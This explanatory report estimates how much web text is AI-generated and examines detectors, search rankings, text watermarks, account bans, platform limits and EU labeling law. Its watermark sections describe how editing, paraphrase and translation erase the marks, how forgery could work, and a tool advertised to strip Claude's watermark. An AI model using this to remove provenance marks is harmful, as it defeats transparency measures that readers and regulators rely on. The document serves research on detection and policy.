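Private users, companies and content farm owners all publish chatbot text on the web, mostly without saying so. Researchers therefore estimate the total by running AI-text detectors on large samples of pages. If they know how often a detector errs, they can use the share of pages it flags to estimate the share that is machine-written.

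### Correcting a detector's count

The calculation needs two rates. Sensitivity is the share of machine-written pages that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of human pages that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged pages consist of the machine-written ones it catches and the human ones it flags by mistake:

Flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

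Prevalence here means the share of pages that are machine-written or machine-edited. Solving for it gives:

Prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 72.5% and a specificity of 95.5%, and it flags 1,810 of 10,000 pages. The share of machine-written pages is then (0.181 + 0.955 − 1) / (0.725 + 0.955 − 1) = 0.136 / 0.68, or 20%. Of the 2,000 machine-written pages, the detector catches 1,450 and misses 550. It also wrongly flags 360 of the 8,000 human-written pages.

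The estimate depends heavily on the two rates. With a sensitivity of 89.9% instead of 72.5%, the same 1,810 flags would imply a prevalence of only 15.9%. Visokay and colleagues had to choose between these two sensitivities for Open Pangram, their main detector. It detected 89.9% of the fully generated English texts they tested it on, but some of those texts came from the same collection as its training texts. Without them, it detected 72.5%.

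Specificity is easier to measure than sensitivity, because researchers can run the detector on pages from before ChatGPT. To measure sensitivity, they need texts they know a machine wrote, and they have to assume that machine-written text on the web resembles those texts.

### About a quarter of all pages

Visokay and colleagues analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that copies part of the public web roughly once a month. They come from 71 snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. Each page has at least 500 characters of main text, which excludes most single posts and comments. The archive also has no pages from many of the big social media platforms.

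The researchers built a Bayesian model rather than putting a single pair of rates into the formula. The model starts with a range of plausible values for each rate, narrows the ranges to fit the data and carries the remaining uncertainty into the final estimate. The researchers treated nearly all flags on pages from before 2022 as mistakes. By that measure, Open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mix English with another language, so the model uses different rates for different kinds of page. Pangram's commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from the same years, which supports treating Open Pangram's flags as mistakes.

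In August 2026, an estimated 23.6% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text (95% range: 22.9% to 24.4%). The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 32.8% on pages only in English and 17.0% on pages with no English. It was 29.5% at addresses ending in .com and about 6% at those ending in .edu or .gov.

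The uncertainty is larger than that narrow range suggests. The model assumes that the detectors' error rates changed once, after 2021, and then stayed the same. Assuming no change gives 27.7%, but fits the data much worse. In a small trial that let the false-positive rate drift gradually, the final estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, because the data alone can't distinguish a rise in machine-written text from a rise in false positives.

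The researchers also ran a second detector, Binoculars, on pages containing English. In the most recent snapshots it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged, so the estimate of 24% depends mainly on Open Pangram. He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, found a likely reason when they tested a method based on Binoculars on sites they had made with the website builder Wix. The method recognised nearly all the sites they made in April 2025. In September 2026, after Wix had overhauled its builder, it recognised none of 67 new sites, while Pangram's commercial detector identified all of them. The Binoculars-based method also missed every site they made with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5.

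### Why published figures range from 9% to 50%

Other researchers have measured different sets of texts. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers 55,400 English articles and "listicles" (list-form articles). Graphite is a digital marketing agency, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled pages as the Internet Archive first saved them in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) checked 186,507 articles from 1,528 newspapers in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. Bestvater and colleagues' Pew Research Center study covers English pages of any age.

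| Study | What it counts | Old or new | Counted as machine-written | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | All | Generated or edited | 23.6% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | All | Generated or edited | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | All | Generated or substantially edited | 10% |
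| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | New | Generated or substantially edited | 35% |
| Graphite | English articles and listicles, early 2026 | New | Mostly generated or AI-assisted | 49.9% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages first archived around mid-2025 | New | Generated or AI-assisted | about 35% |
| Russell and colleagues | US newspaper articles, summer 2025 | New | Wholly or partly generated | 9.1% |

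Of these figures, only those from Visokay and colleagues are corrected for both kinds of detector error. All the figures are far below the 90% that Europol, the European Union's police agency, projected in 2022 for 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*. Axios also notes that some paywalled sites, whose text is presumably human-written, block Common Crawl. The shares measured in that archive may therefore be too high for the web as a whole.

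The age of the pages explains much of the spread. Pew's 10% and 35% are consistent if roughly a quarter of the sampled pages appeared after ChatGPT's release, allowing for 1% false positives on the older ones. However, Bestvater and colleagues could date only the 10% to 15% of pages that carry a publication date in their code. A blog post is probably more likely to include a date than a plumber's home page, so the 35% may not hold for new pages in general.

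Estimates also depend on the type of page counted. Graphite counted only articles and listicles, which companies publish in bulk to attract visitors from search engines. The machine-written share is much lower in newspapers, possibly because they have editors and reputations to protect. Dolezal and colleagues included any page with a paragraph of at least 100 words and ran the detector only on the longest paragraph, so a page with one generated passage and several human ones could be classified as either, depending on which was longest.

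Graphite found that the machine-written share of new articles had stayed near 50% since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found faster growth over the same period. The two findings are compatible because the machine-written share of the whole web can rise while the share among new pages stays the same. For example, if a web of 100 human-written pages has its 20 oldest pages replaced every year, and half of the new pages are machine-written, the machine-written share of the whole web rises by 10 points a year for five years.

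None of this explains why Visokay and colleagues put the machine-written share of English pages at 32.8%, while Bestvater and colleagues at Pew put it at 10%. Both teams ran Open Pangram on English pages of all ages from Common Crawl. Correcting for detector errors accounts for little of the gap. If the detector also caught 72.5% of machine-written pages in Pew's sample and wrongly flagged 1% of human ones, the correction would raise 10% only to about 13%.

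The teams also prepared their pages differently. Visokay and colleagues dropped pages with little text and removed menus and other clutter before running the detector. They estimate that without these steps, the detector would have flagged 13% to 19% of English pages, closer to Pew's figure but still above it. They also set their own threshold for flagging a page. Until someone runs both procedures on the same pages, the share for English could plausibly be well below a third.

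Most of these studies also share a possible source of error, because they rely on detectors from one company. Visokay, Bestvater, Dolezal, Russell and their colleagues all used a Pangram product as their main detector, and Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, is a co-author of the newspaper study. Bestvater and colleagues checked Open Pangram against Pangram's commercial detector on 62,370 pages, and the two agreed on 96% of them. But because most pages are human-written, two detectors that flagged pages at random at the same rates would have agreed on about 90%.

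The rise in machine-written text is well established, although its exact level is uncertain. Some of the evidence comes from outside Pangram. Graphite averaged Pangram's results with those of two competitors, GPTZero and Copyleaks, and found a similar trend with each. A study by He and Govindan, using Binoculars, found that generated text dominated 2% of the sites that first appeared in their sample in late 2022 and 25% of those that first appeared in the first half of 2025. Bestvater and colleagues also counted phrases directly and found that, on pages published since ChatGPT's release, the pattern "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled in frequency between 2023 and 2026.

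### From pages to readers

People see machine-written text only if they open the page it is on, and much of it is on obscure sites. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six tiers by PageRank, a score that is high for sites with links from many other well-linked sites. In August 2026, machine-written or machine-edited text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top tier, which includes WordPress.org and the European Union's site, and on 27.5% of pages in the lowest, which includes a dog-walking service and a pizza restaurant. The two lowest tiers accounted for 78.8% of the increase since December 2021. They also hold 70.5% of the pages, so they would have accounted for most of the increase even if machine-written text had spread evenly across the tiers.

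PageRank also gives a crude estimate of readership, since a site's score can stand for the share of time that a person clicking on links at random would spend there. Averaged over the whole study, the top tier has about 4% of the pages but 30% of this imaginary reader's time. If each tier were weighted by that time instead of by its number of pages, the overall share of machine-written or edited text would be between 16% and 21%, compared with 23.6% of pages.

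Real people don't click at random, though. Many sites link to WordPress.org because it supplies their software, not because their visitors want to read it. A newspaper or a recipe site may have far more readers than you would guess from the number of links to it.

Newspapers are a better test because their print circulation is known. Russell and colleagues matched about half of the articles to circulation figures, mostly from 2019. The detector flagged 1.7% of articles at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. The larger papers may still account for more exposure. If one paper has 500,000 readers, another has 10,000, and each reader reads 100 articles, then at these rates the large paper's readers would see machine-written text 850,000 times and the small paper's readers 93,000 times.

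The detector flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, compared with 0.7% of their news articles from the same period. Senators, chief executives and Nobel laureates signed some of the flagged pieces. In a sense, they are also private users relaying chatbot output, but they reach a national newspaper's audience. Most of the flagged pieces seemed to mix human and generated passages, so the writers may have used a chatbot for only part of the work.

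### Machine-written pages in search results

Many pages depend on search engines for their readers. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* reports that AI generated 14% of the articles ranking in Google and that these tended to rank below human-written ones. Graphite suspects that growth in AI-generated articles levelled off because of these lower rankings, since publishers have less reason to produce articles that bring in few visitors.

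The 14% is not directly comparable to the 50% share among new articles, because search engines also list articles from before ChatGPT, nearly all of which people wrote. If half of the ranking articles were that old, AI would have generated 28% of the newer ones. Machine-written articles would still be underrepresented, but by much less. Graphite advises companies on how to rank in search engines, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

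The researchers He and Govindan found that sites dominated by generated text ranked almost as high as others on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. In 2025 they searched for the titles of 10,000 how-to articles and classified 18,169 of the sites in the top 20 results. Generated text dominated 13.6% of them. These sites had a median rank of 12, compared with 11 for the others, and each appeared in the results about as often as each of the others. Google may penalise generated text more than Bing does, or generated text may do unusually well on how-to questions.

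Bing did not seem to favour such sites either. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025), an earlier poster from the same project, reports that generated text dominated about 10% of the sites in Bing's results. In a random sample of the web, the share was also about 10% among sites that Common Crawl first visited in 2024 or 2025. It was 4.3% across the whole sample, which included many older sites.

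Machine-written pages appear in many searches even though they fill a modest share of the results. The sites that He and Govindan identified filled about 15,000 of roughly 200,000 places in the results, or 7.5%, but 43.8% of the searches had at least one in the top 10, and 63.5% had one in the top 20. These are minimum figures, because the researchers could not classify most of the sites and their detector misses text from newer models. The figures don't measure how many people read the pages, but somebody who looks up several things a day would soon come across a link to one.

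### Does limited attention protect readers?

Some people see no reason to worry about the volume of machine-written text, because readers' time is limited. If nobody reads the extra text, human mediation doesn't need to limit it.

The argument is right that people will not read more as the web grows, but the machine-written share of what they read can still rise. Someone who reads 100 pages a week will still read 100 if the web grows tenfold, but 14 of them might now be machine-written where none were before. Limited attention would keep that number at zero only if machine-written text stayed on pages that people never open. The figures show that it also appears in search results and, less often than elsewhere, on well-linked sites and in large newspapers.

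In DoubleVerify's figures, average traffic per site fell as content farms multiplied, but the farms' total traffic still rose. The extra pages therefore attracted readers, who either spent more time online or read less of something else.

Graphite did not measure how many people visited the articles in its sample of new writing, though it suspects that the machine-written ones got less traffic. Visit counts would also miss people who get the text secondhand, such as those who read an article's claims in a chatbot's answer without opening the article. According to Graphite's search study, AI generated 18% of the articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited in their answers.

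### Who published the text, and did anyone check it?

Because detectors analyse only the wording, these studies can't show who posted a text, whether anyone reviewed it, or whether it came from a chatbot window or an automated program. Russell and colleagues stress that when an article mixes human and generated passages, they cannot tell how AI was used.

Mistakes in published text give some indirect evidence of how well it was checked. Russell and colleagues report hallucinations, meaning invented claims, in 41% of the articles that the detector labelled as AI-generated, about eight times the rate in human articles. Any review those articles received did not catch everything. He and Govindan found a website where every new car-maintenance guide began with a stray formatting code, of the kind chatbots put before program code, that anyone reading the first line would have noticed.

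Dolezal and colleagues found no sign that false statements were more common across the web in months with more machine-written text, although three quarters of the Americans they surveyed believed they were seeing more false statements. The comparison covers only 33 monthly samples, so it could easily have missed a moderate increase. The finding also doesn't show whether people corrected the machine's errors before publishing or human writers make about as many.

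Page counts also don't measure how many people decided to publish. He and Govindan traced 18 websites to a single advertising account, so one payee collects the revenue from all of them. Each site covers a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credits every article to one invented author. Together the sites have more than 290,000 posts, and they add as much to a page count as 290,000 people who each read a chatbot's answer, corrected it and put it online.

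## Watermarks, account bans and posting limits

Developers and platforms can't check hundreds of thousands of posts one by one, whether a single owner or many people published them, but they can take measures that don't depend on how carefully anyone has read a text. A developer can mark everything its model writes and close accounts that mass-produce similar material. Sites that receive the text can limit how much they accept, delete it, show it to fewer people or stop taking submissions.

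### How SynthID-Text marks a text

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. Readers don't notice it, but a detector with the right secret key can test for it. Google has used its SynthID-Text method in its Gemini chatbot since 2024, and Anthropic uses a version of it in Claude.

A language model writes one token at a time, after working out how likely each possible next token is. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where "overcast" and "grey" would both do. Normally a random number settles the choice. SynthID-Text uses a knockout tournament instead, which *MirrorMark* (2026) and *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) describe in much the same way:

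1. The software combines the secret key with the last few tokens to produce a seed, a number that fixes the scores used at this point in the text.
2. It draws candidates according to the model's own probabilities. A tournament of two rounds needs four candidates, one of three rounds needs eight, and a likely word may be drawn more than once.
3. The seed gives every word a score for each round, for example 0 or 1.
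4. The candidates meet in pairs. The one with the higher score goes through, and chance decides a tie.
5. The winner of the last round becomes the next word.

Suppose the four candidates are "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "windy", and only "overcast" scores 1 in the first round. It beats the first "grey", while the second "grey" ties with "windy" and wins the random tiebreak. If "grey" then scores 1 in the second round and "overcast" scores 0, the model writes "grey". The scores depend on the preceding words, so the watermark doesn't make Claude more likely to write "grey" in general.

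The pattern is strong only where the model has a real choice. In a tournament with one round and scores of 0 or 1, two different candidates give a winning score of 1 three times out of four, because one of them having a 1 is enough. If both candidates are the same word, the score is 1 only half the time. With c as the chance that both draws produce the same word:

Average score = 1/2 + (1 − c)/4

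For two equally likely words, c is 0.5 and the average score is 0.625. If one word has a probability of 99%, c is about 0.98 and the average is 0.505, almost the same as the 0.5 expected without a watermark. This is why computer code and short factual answers carry so little of the signal.

To test a passage, the detector uses the key to recalculate each token's score, then averages the scores. It can do this without the user's question or the model, but the passage must be fairly long, since a few high scores could be luck. Suppose each token scores 0 or 1, and watermarked tokens average 0.6. Of 200 unmarked tokens, about 100 would score 1, and the total would reach 117 or more by chance only 1% of the time. Watermarked passages of that length average a total of 120, so a detector that flags totals of 117 or more catches about 69% of them. With 400 tokens, the threshold for 1% false positives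 is 224, watermarked passages average 240, and the detector catches about 95%.

### Copying, editing and translating

Copying and pasting leaves the watermark intact because the pattern is in the words. A screenshot also preserves it, but somebody has to convert the image to text before a detector can read it.

Each token's watermark score depends on the preceding tokens as well as the token itself, so changing one token can disrupt several scores. If the score depends on four preceding tokens, changing a tenth of the tokens at random leaves 59% of the scores intact (0.9 to the fifth power), and changing a quarter leaves 24%.

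OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, also depends on preceding tokens and weakens just as quickly. Desmarais reports the company's results for edited text in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules*, and Rijo (2026) reports those for unedited text in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two small models, using answers to 500 open-ended questions. They set the detectors so that they would wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked texts.

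| Watermark | Text tested | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 200 tokens of prose | 39% |
| SynthID-Text | 400 tokens of prose | 56% to 59% |
| textGrain | 200 tokens on psychology | about 80% |
| textGrain | 400 tokens on psychology | about 95% |
| textGrain | 400 tokens, in the editing test, before any edits | 92% |
| textGrain | the same, with 10% of words replaced by synonyms | 66% |
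| textGrain | the same, with up to 25% replaced | 17% |

The two sets of figures come from different models and texts, so they don't prove that textGrain is the better method. OpenAI says textGrain matched or beat the alternatives, including SynthID-Text, but Rijo found no figures for that comparison in OpenAI's documents. Nemecek and colleagues' results also don't show how well Google or Anthropic can detect their own watermarks, since nobody outside those companies knows what settings they use. The open-source detector did barely better than chance on code.

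textGrain also has a weakness in theory. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, prove that its basic form leaves heavily edited and fairly predictable text undetectable in some cases where two earlier kinds of watermark could still be found. textGrain deliberately uses up only part of the randomness in the model's choices, so that answers stay varied, but this alone doesn't explain the weakness. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee constructed another watermark that preserves just as much randomness and is still detectable in a case where textGrain is not. They attribute the problem to the table that textGrain uses to link words to the key's random numbers, which has a fixed number of columns.

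A complete paraphrase usually removes a watermark. In Tamim and Khan (2026), *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, a small model paraphrased texts with the open-source SynthID-Text watermark. The detector missed 58 of 59 paraphrases of texts it had previously recognised, but it had recognised only 6 of the 30 originals, so the result rests on very few texts.

Translation can remove a watermark or add one. If another program translates Claude's answer, the wording changes and the watermark is lost. If Claude translates something a person wrote, the translation carries Claude's watermark because Claude generated every word. OpenAI's detector is also less reliable outside English. Lupa.cz's *Nevymahatelné nařízení EU* puts the detector's detection rate at 42% to 69% for other European languages.

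The European Union's code of practice on marking AI content, which many developers have signed, asks for marks only on texts longer than 200 tokens (about 150 words), according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*. A 100-word LinkedIn post is too short to be covered.

Someone could also exploit a watermark that survives editing by changing a few words of a harmless marked text to make it malicious, leaving the developer looking responsible. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) concludes that techniques able to survive editing are open to this kind of forgery, while unforgeable signed labels are easy to remove.

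Watermarks therefore work best on long texts that people publish exactly as the model wrote them. These include much of what content farms produce and many posts by users who copied an answer unchanged. But a watermark doesn't show whether the user checked the text, because someone who checked every fact and found nothing to correct would publish the same marked text as someone who read none of it.

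### Who uses watermarks, and who can test for them

As of late 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all watermark text, though to different extents. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 Claude models that carry the mark. Anthropic applies it worldwide, including when people use Claude through other companies' cloud services. With some older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the randomness settings.

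OpenAI watermarks ChatGPT's text only for users in the European Union, where the feature went live in November, according to Clubic's *L'UE impose un marquage pour les contenus générés par IA*. Companies that build on its models can turn the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. Most of ChatGPT's billion weekly users therefore produce unmarked text. About 190 organisations, including Meta and Microsoft, have signed the European code, but watermarking is one of several techniques the code accepts, so signatories don't necessarily watermark text. People who run a freely downloadable model on their own computer can leave the watermark out.

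Few people can use the detectors. Anthropic offers its detector to regulators, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and some other groups, but does not name social networks or search engines among them. OpenAI approves researchers and expert organisations case by case. Even a platform with access would have to run a separate test for each developer, because each has its own key.

A watermark does not by itself reduce any term in the formula for total exposure (users × outputs per user × relay rate × average audience per relay). It could lower the relay rate if people hesitated to post marked text, or the average audience if platforms showed such text to fewer people. Világgazdaság's *Vége lehet az AI-tartalmak vadnyugati korszakának* (2026) predicts that search engines may come to use watermarks in ranking. Google DeepMind (2024), which developed the watermarking tool SynthID, wrote that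 it "isn't a silver bullet".

### Finding accounts that belong together

A developer can close accounts to reduce the number of users or the outputs each one gets. OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, a policy page updated in July 2026, lists the tools the company uses to find violations on its services. They include classifiers (programs that sort content into categories), reasoning models and hash-matching, which compares a short fingerprint of a file with those of known files. OpenAI can then warn users, restrict their accounts or stop them from sharing particular content. The page doesn't explain how the company identifies accounts that belong to the same operator.

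In principle, an investigator could start with one account that asks for comments in bulk, search the developer's records for accounts with nearly identical instructions, and check whether those accounts share a payment card, a network address or working hours. Similar answers alone would be poor evidence, because chatbots give similar answers to unconnected people. Unconnected people also make similar requests, as students do when they have the same essay question. An unusual template used by twenty accounts, all active at the same hours, is much harder to explain innocently.

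Video platforms can use the same approach. The Indian Express reports that Google researchers looked for groups of accounts that uploaded at a suspicious pace or used repetitive templates, rather than judging one video at a time. They found 50,000 clusters, and the video service removed 130,000 channels over six months. If the removed channels were the ones in those clusters, the average cluster had two or three channels.

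A chatbot's developer has a harder task than a video service because it holds only the conversations, not the posts users make from them. The developer could search the public web for its own output, but it can't read private groups, and an edited post won't match exactly. So it usually needs somebody to supply a suspicious post first. OpenAI could match the comments from six X accounts to one ChatGPT user because it had both the comments and the batch they came from.

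Watermarks don't close this gap. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing that identifies a user, and OpenAI's detector shows only whether a text carries the company's mark. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a developer could give each customer a different key, then identify whose text it was by trying each key. Outsiders couldn't tell if a developer was doing this. Such a system would make it easier to trace spammers, but also whistleblowers who used a chatbot to tidy up a complaint.

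Banned users can start again elsewhere, so a ban is more useful against operators who have spent months building accounts than against someone who wants 50 fake reviews the same day.

### Limits set by the places that receive the text

Platforms and publishers see the posts that developers can't, and they have tried four kinds of rule.

In September 2023, after complaints about large numbers of apparently machine-written books, Amazon limited authors on its self-publishing service to three new titles a day. Amazon said very few publishers would be affected, which is plausible because the limit still allows 1,095 books a year. The cap reduces how much the most prolific accounts can publish, but it doesn't limit the number of authors, so the total number of books can keep growing.

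In August 2025, editors of the English Wikipedia agreed to let administrators immediately delete pages with clear signs that nobody had reviewed a chatbot's text, such as a remark addressed to the chatbot's user or references to works that don't exist. Contested pages normally go through a discussion of about a week. If a page gets 10 views a day, deleting it after one day instead of seven cuts its total views from 70 to 10. The rule is unusual in targeting missing review rather than the use of AI, but it catches only people careless enough to leave such traces. An editor who deletes the chatbot's opening remark but leaves its false claims in place passes the most obvious check.

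Google ranks pages lower if it judges that they offer little of value, and may treat mass production as spam, as Világgazdaság explains. It doesn't ban text simply for being AI-generated. Since March 2024 its spam policy has covered "scaled content abuse", meaning producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, whether people or machines write them. In April 2024 Google announced that its changes that spring had cut low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%. That is a large effect on the average audience, but Google both defined the category and measured the reduction, and Brown Brothers Media still drew much of its traffic from Google the following year.

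LinkedIn said in July 2026 that "AI slop is a top priority for all of us" and built a button for reporting it, according to The Indian Express. (Slop is a common name for low-grade generated content.) The button can reduce a post's audience only if LinkedIn acts on the reports, and readers will mostly report posts that sound like a machine, so a false statistic in natural prose would probably go unreported. TikTok and Pinterest let users turn down the amount of AI content they see, which reduces exposure only for people who notice it and mind it.

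The fourth kind of rule ends payments that encourage people to post. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, used to pay people who reported security flaws in it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, ended the payments at the end of January 2026 after a stream of worthless reports, many of which seemed to come from chatbots. In 2026 X also banned apps that paid people for posting. Its head of product at the time said they had encouraged "a tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam". Both decisions lower the relay rate by removing a reason to post, but they don't affect people who post for other reasons, such as the sales manager on LinkedIn. They can also deter honest contributors who relied on the money.

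### Halving the relay rate or capping the venues

These measures respond differently to growth. In the illustrative week described earlier, a billion users posted 10 million chatbot outputs, which got 500 million views. Suppose those posts were spread evenly over 10,000 venues, such as forums and publishing sites, so that each received 1,000. One possible measure halves the relay rate, and another limits each venue to 1,000 generated posts a week.

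| Use of chatbots | Views with no measure | Relay rate halved | Cap at each venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 500 million | 250 million | 500 million |
| Doubled | 1 billion | 500 million | 500 million |
| Doubled twice | 2 billion | 1 billion | 500 million |

Halving the relay rate helps immediately, but the gain disappears if use doubles. The cap has no effect at first, but later it holds the total steady however much use grows, as long as the number of venues and the audience per post stay the same.

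That condition may well fail. If the number of venues doubles along with use, the cap has no effect. Rejected posts may also move to sites without a cap. After the first doubling, the venues reject 10 million posts a week. If half of those move and get 10 views each, they add 50 million views and raise the total to 550 million, which is still far below a billion.

Unlike the cap in the table, Amazon's limit applies to each author rather than to the whole store, so twice as many authors may publish twice as many books. A limit of three a day per person also does nothing about relays by ordinary users, because the average user in the illustrative week posts a chatbot output at a rate of about once every two years.

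A cap on the whole venue has the opposite problem, because it blocks posts regardless of what they say. If a forum accepts only the first 1,000 generated posts it receives, the share that are faulty is probably the same as before. If the forum can't tell which posts are generated, it has to cap all of them, which also blocks people who wrote their own. A measure that halves the relay rate by getting users to check their text would work better, since the posts they drop would mostly be faulty.

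### What the platforms say they removed

The Indian Express collected several figures on removals. Spotify said it took down 75 million bulk uploads, duplicates and other "spammy" tracks in a year. TikTok removed more than 377,000 videos in the first three months of 2026 for breaking its AI rules, and said it had automatically labelled more than 3 billion videos as AI-generated. Most of these figures concern music and video rather than chatbot text, and Spotify's total includes duplicates that may be unrelated to AI.

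The companies supplied these numbers themselves. Removal counts are also hard to interpret without knowing how many posts stayed up. A platform that removes twice as many posts as last year may have become stricter, or it may have received twice as many.

Outsiders can measure how much AI-generated material users still see. In an experiment the year before, the video company Kapwing found that AI slop made up more than 20% of the first short videos that YouTube served to new users. Pangram has made similar measurements of text on LinkedIn and X. These measurements show roughly how much gets through, but not whether the platform removed the right accounts. YouTube told The Indian Express that its researchers' paper "doesn't reflect the many layers of defense" it uses and that it has safeguards for well-intentioned creators. Some digital media experts still worried that searching for clusters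 could penalise honest people who publish a lot. An independent reviewer would have to examine a random sample of the removed channels to find out whether it does.

### Who bears the costs

Every automatic test wrongly flags some human-written posts. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a platform that receives 10 million human-written posts a week would flag 100,000 of them. If it tested each post for three developers' watermarks, and the three tests erred independently, it would flag nearly 300,000. The rate may also be higher on unusual text. Tamim and Khan's SynthID-Text detector flagged 10 of 184 human-written texts (5.4%) that a model without a watermark had paraphrased. Those texts were no longer purely human, but they contained no watermark.

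Substack, a newsletter platform, introduced a detector from Pangram that readers can run on posts, replies and comments of more than 100 words. Some authors said it classed their own writing as AI-generated and left them to defend their reputations against a score they couldn't examine.

Leaving the judgment to readers would not avoid this. Elmas found that members of the Reddit group that judges whether images and videos are real wrongly called 55 of 166 real posts AI-generated and missed 24 of 119 generated ones. Their odds of rejecting a real post rose about 16% a month over the year. People may judge text differently, but a button for reporting AI slop encourages the same suspicion.

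Ordinary AI-text detectors flag non-native writers of English more often because a limited vocabulary looks predictable, as Nemecek and colleagues explain. A watermark detector should not make that mistake, because it checks for a key rather than a style. But these writers have more reason to ask a chatbot to translate or polish their work, which can give it a real watermark. OpenAI gave this uneven burden as one reason for holding back an earlier text watermark in 2024. If a researcher wrote a paper in Portuguese and had Claude translate it, the text would be marked even though it contained only the researcher's own ideas. A journal or platform that treated the mark as a sign of slop would be penalising the researcher for not writing in English.

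The same may happen to press officers. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press release that people drafted and Claude only tidied up could end up with an AI signature. Anthropic says that proofread text can carry the mark, but that a light proofread might change too few words for a detector to notice. The risk therefore grows as Claude rewrites more of the text, and users without access to the detector can't tell how much rewriting it would notice. CREATe, a British centre for research on copyright, expects watermarks of this kind to catch both too much and too little.

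Users also feared that watermarks would spoil Claude's answers, and some cancelled their subscriptions. The evidence that watermarks harm answers is weak. In Nemecek and colleagues' tests, the watermark changed prose no more than rerunning the model with a different random seed did. The share of working programs fell from 63.8% to 60.7% on one of the two models and did not fall on the other.

Stenberg wrote in July 2025 that each report to curl occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours, and that only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine. If three people spend half an hour each on a report, 100 reports take 150 hours and yield five real flaws, or 30 hours of work per flaw. The person who sends a false report may have spent a minute on it. Caps and closed channels save moderators time because fewer reports reach them, whereas deletion and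 reporting buttons take up their time.

Strict rules can also push people to other tools and sites. A tool advertised as removing Claude's watermark collected more than 10,000 stars (a kind of bookmark) on the software site GitHub within a week of Anthropic's announcement, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. Users who dislike watermarks can switch to a downloadable model that has none, and authors turned away by one shop can try another with fewer checks. Camille François, who studies harmful technologies at Columbia University, told The Indian Express that platforms which handle AI content badly "will see people walk and go to other places". This often still reduces total exposure, because the other places tend to have fewer readers, but those readers see more unreviewed text on sites with the fewest people to check it.

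## What the law requires of people who republish chatbot text

A chatbot's false answer usually reaches the public through the model's developer, the user who posts the answer and the platform that displays the post. The European Union, China and the United States divide responsibility among these parties differently. In the European Union, a private user who posts one answer has no duty to label it. In China, the user must declare that the text is AI-generated. In the United States, the user may have to pay damages if the answer defames someone.

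### The duty to label in the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 50* reproduces the two rules on generated text in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. A "provider", such as the company that offers a chatbot, must mark its system's output so that software can detect it, for example with a watermark. A "deployer", meaning a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, must tell readers that a text is AI-generated if it publishes the text to inform the public "on matters of public interest".

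A deployer need not tell readers that a text is AI-generated if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The law's definition of a deployer, reprinted by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, also excludes anyone using AI in "a personal non-professional activity".

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these terms, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Text counts as published if a fairly large and indefinite number of unrelated people can read it, at once or one after another. A message to a small closed group does not count, and neither does a chatbot's news summary that only the person who asked for it can see. A chatbot could therefore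 give the same false summary to a million people separately without it counting as published.

Providers' duty to mark chatbot output and publishers' duty to label it both began on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, but publishers got no delay. Both duties are fully in force as of early December 2026. Text that a chatbot wrote before August also needs a label if someone publishes it on or after 2 August.

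The voluntary code of practice that many developers have signed sets out practical ways to comply. Munch (2026) notes in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that independent experts drew it up. The Commission published the code on 10 June 2026 and later judged it adequate. Companies that sign can show that they comply with the law by following the code. Others must show this another way and may face more requests for information.

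### A private user, a newspaper and a content farm

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a new vaccine is safe and posts the answer to 100,000 followers. If they earn nothing from the account and have no professional reason to post, they are not a deployer, so they don't have to check the answer or label it. The European Commission even exempts people who make deep fakes (realistic fake pictures, audio or video) in a personal capacity and spread them on social media.

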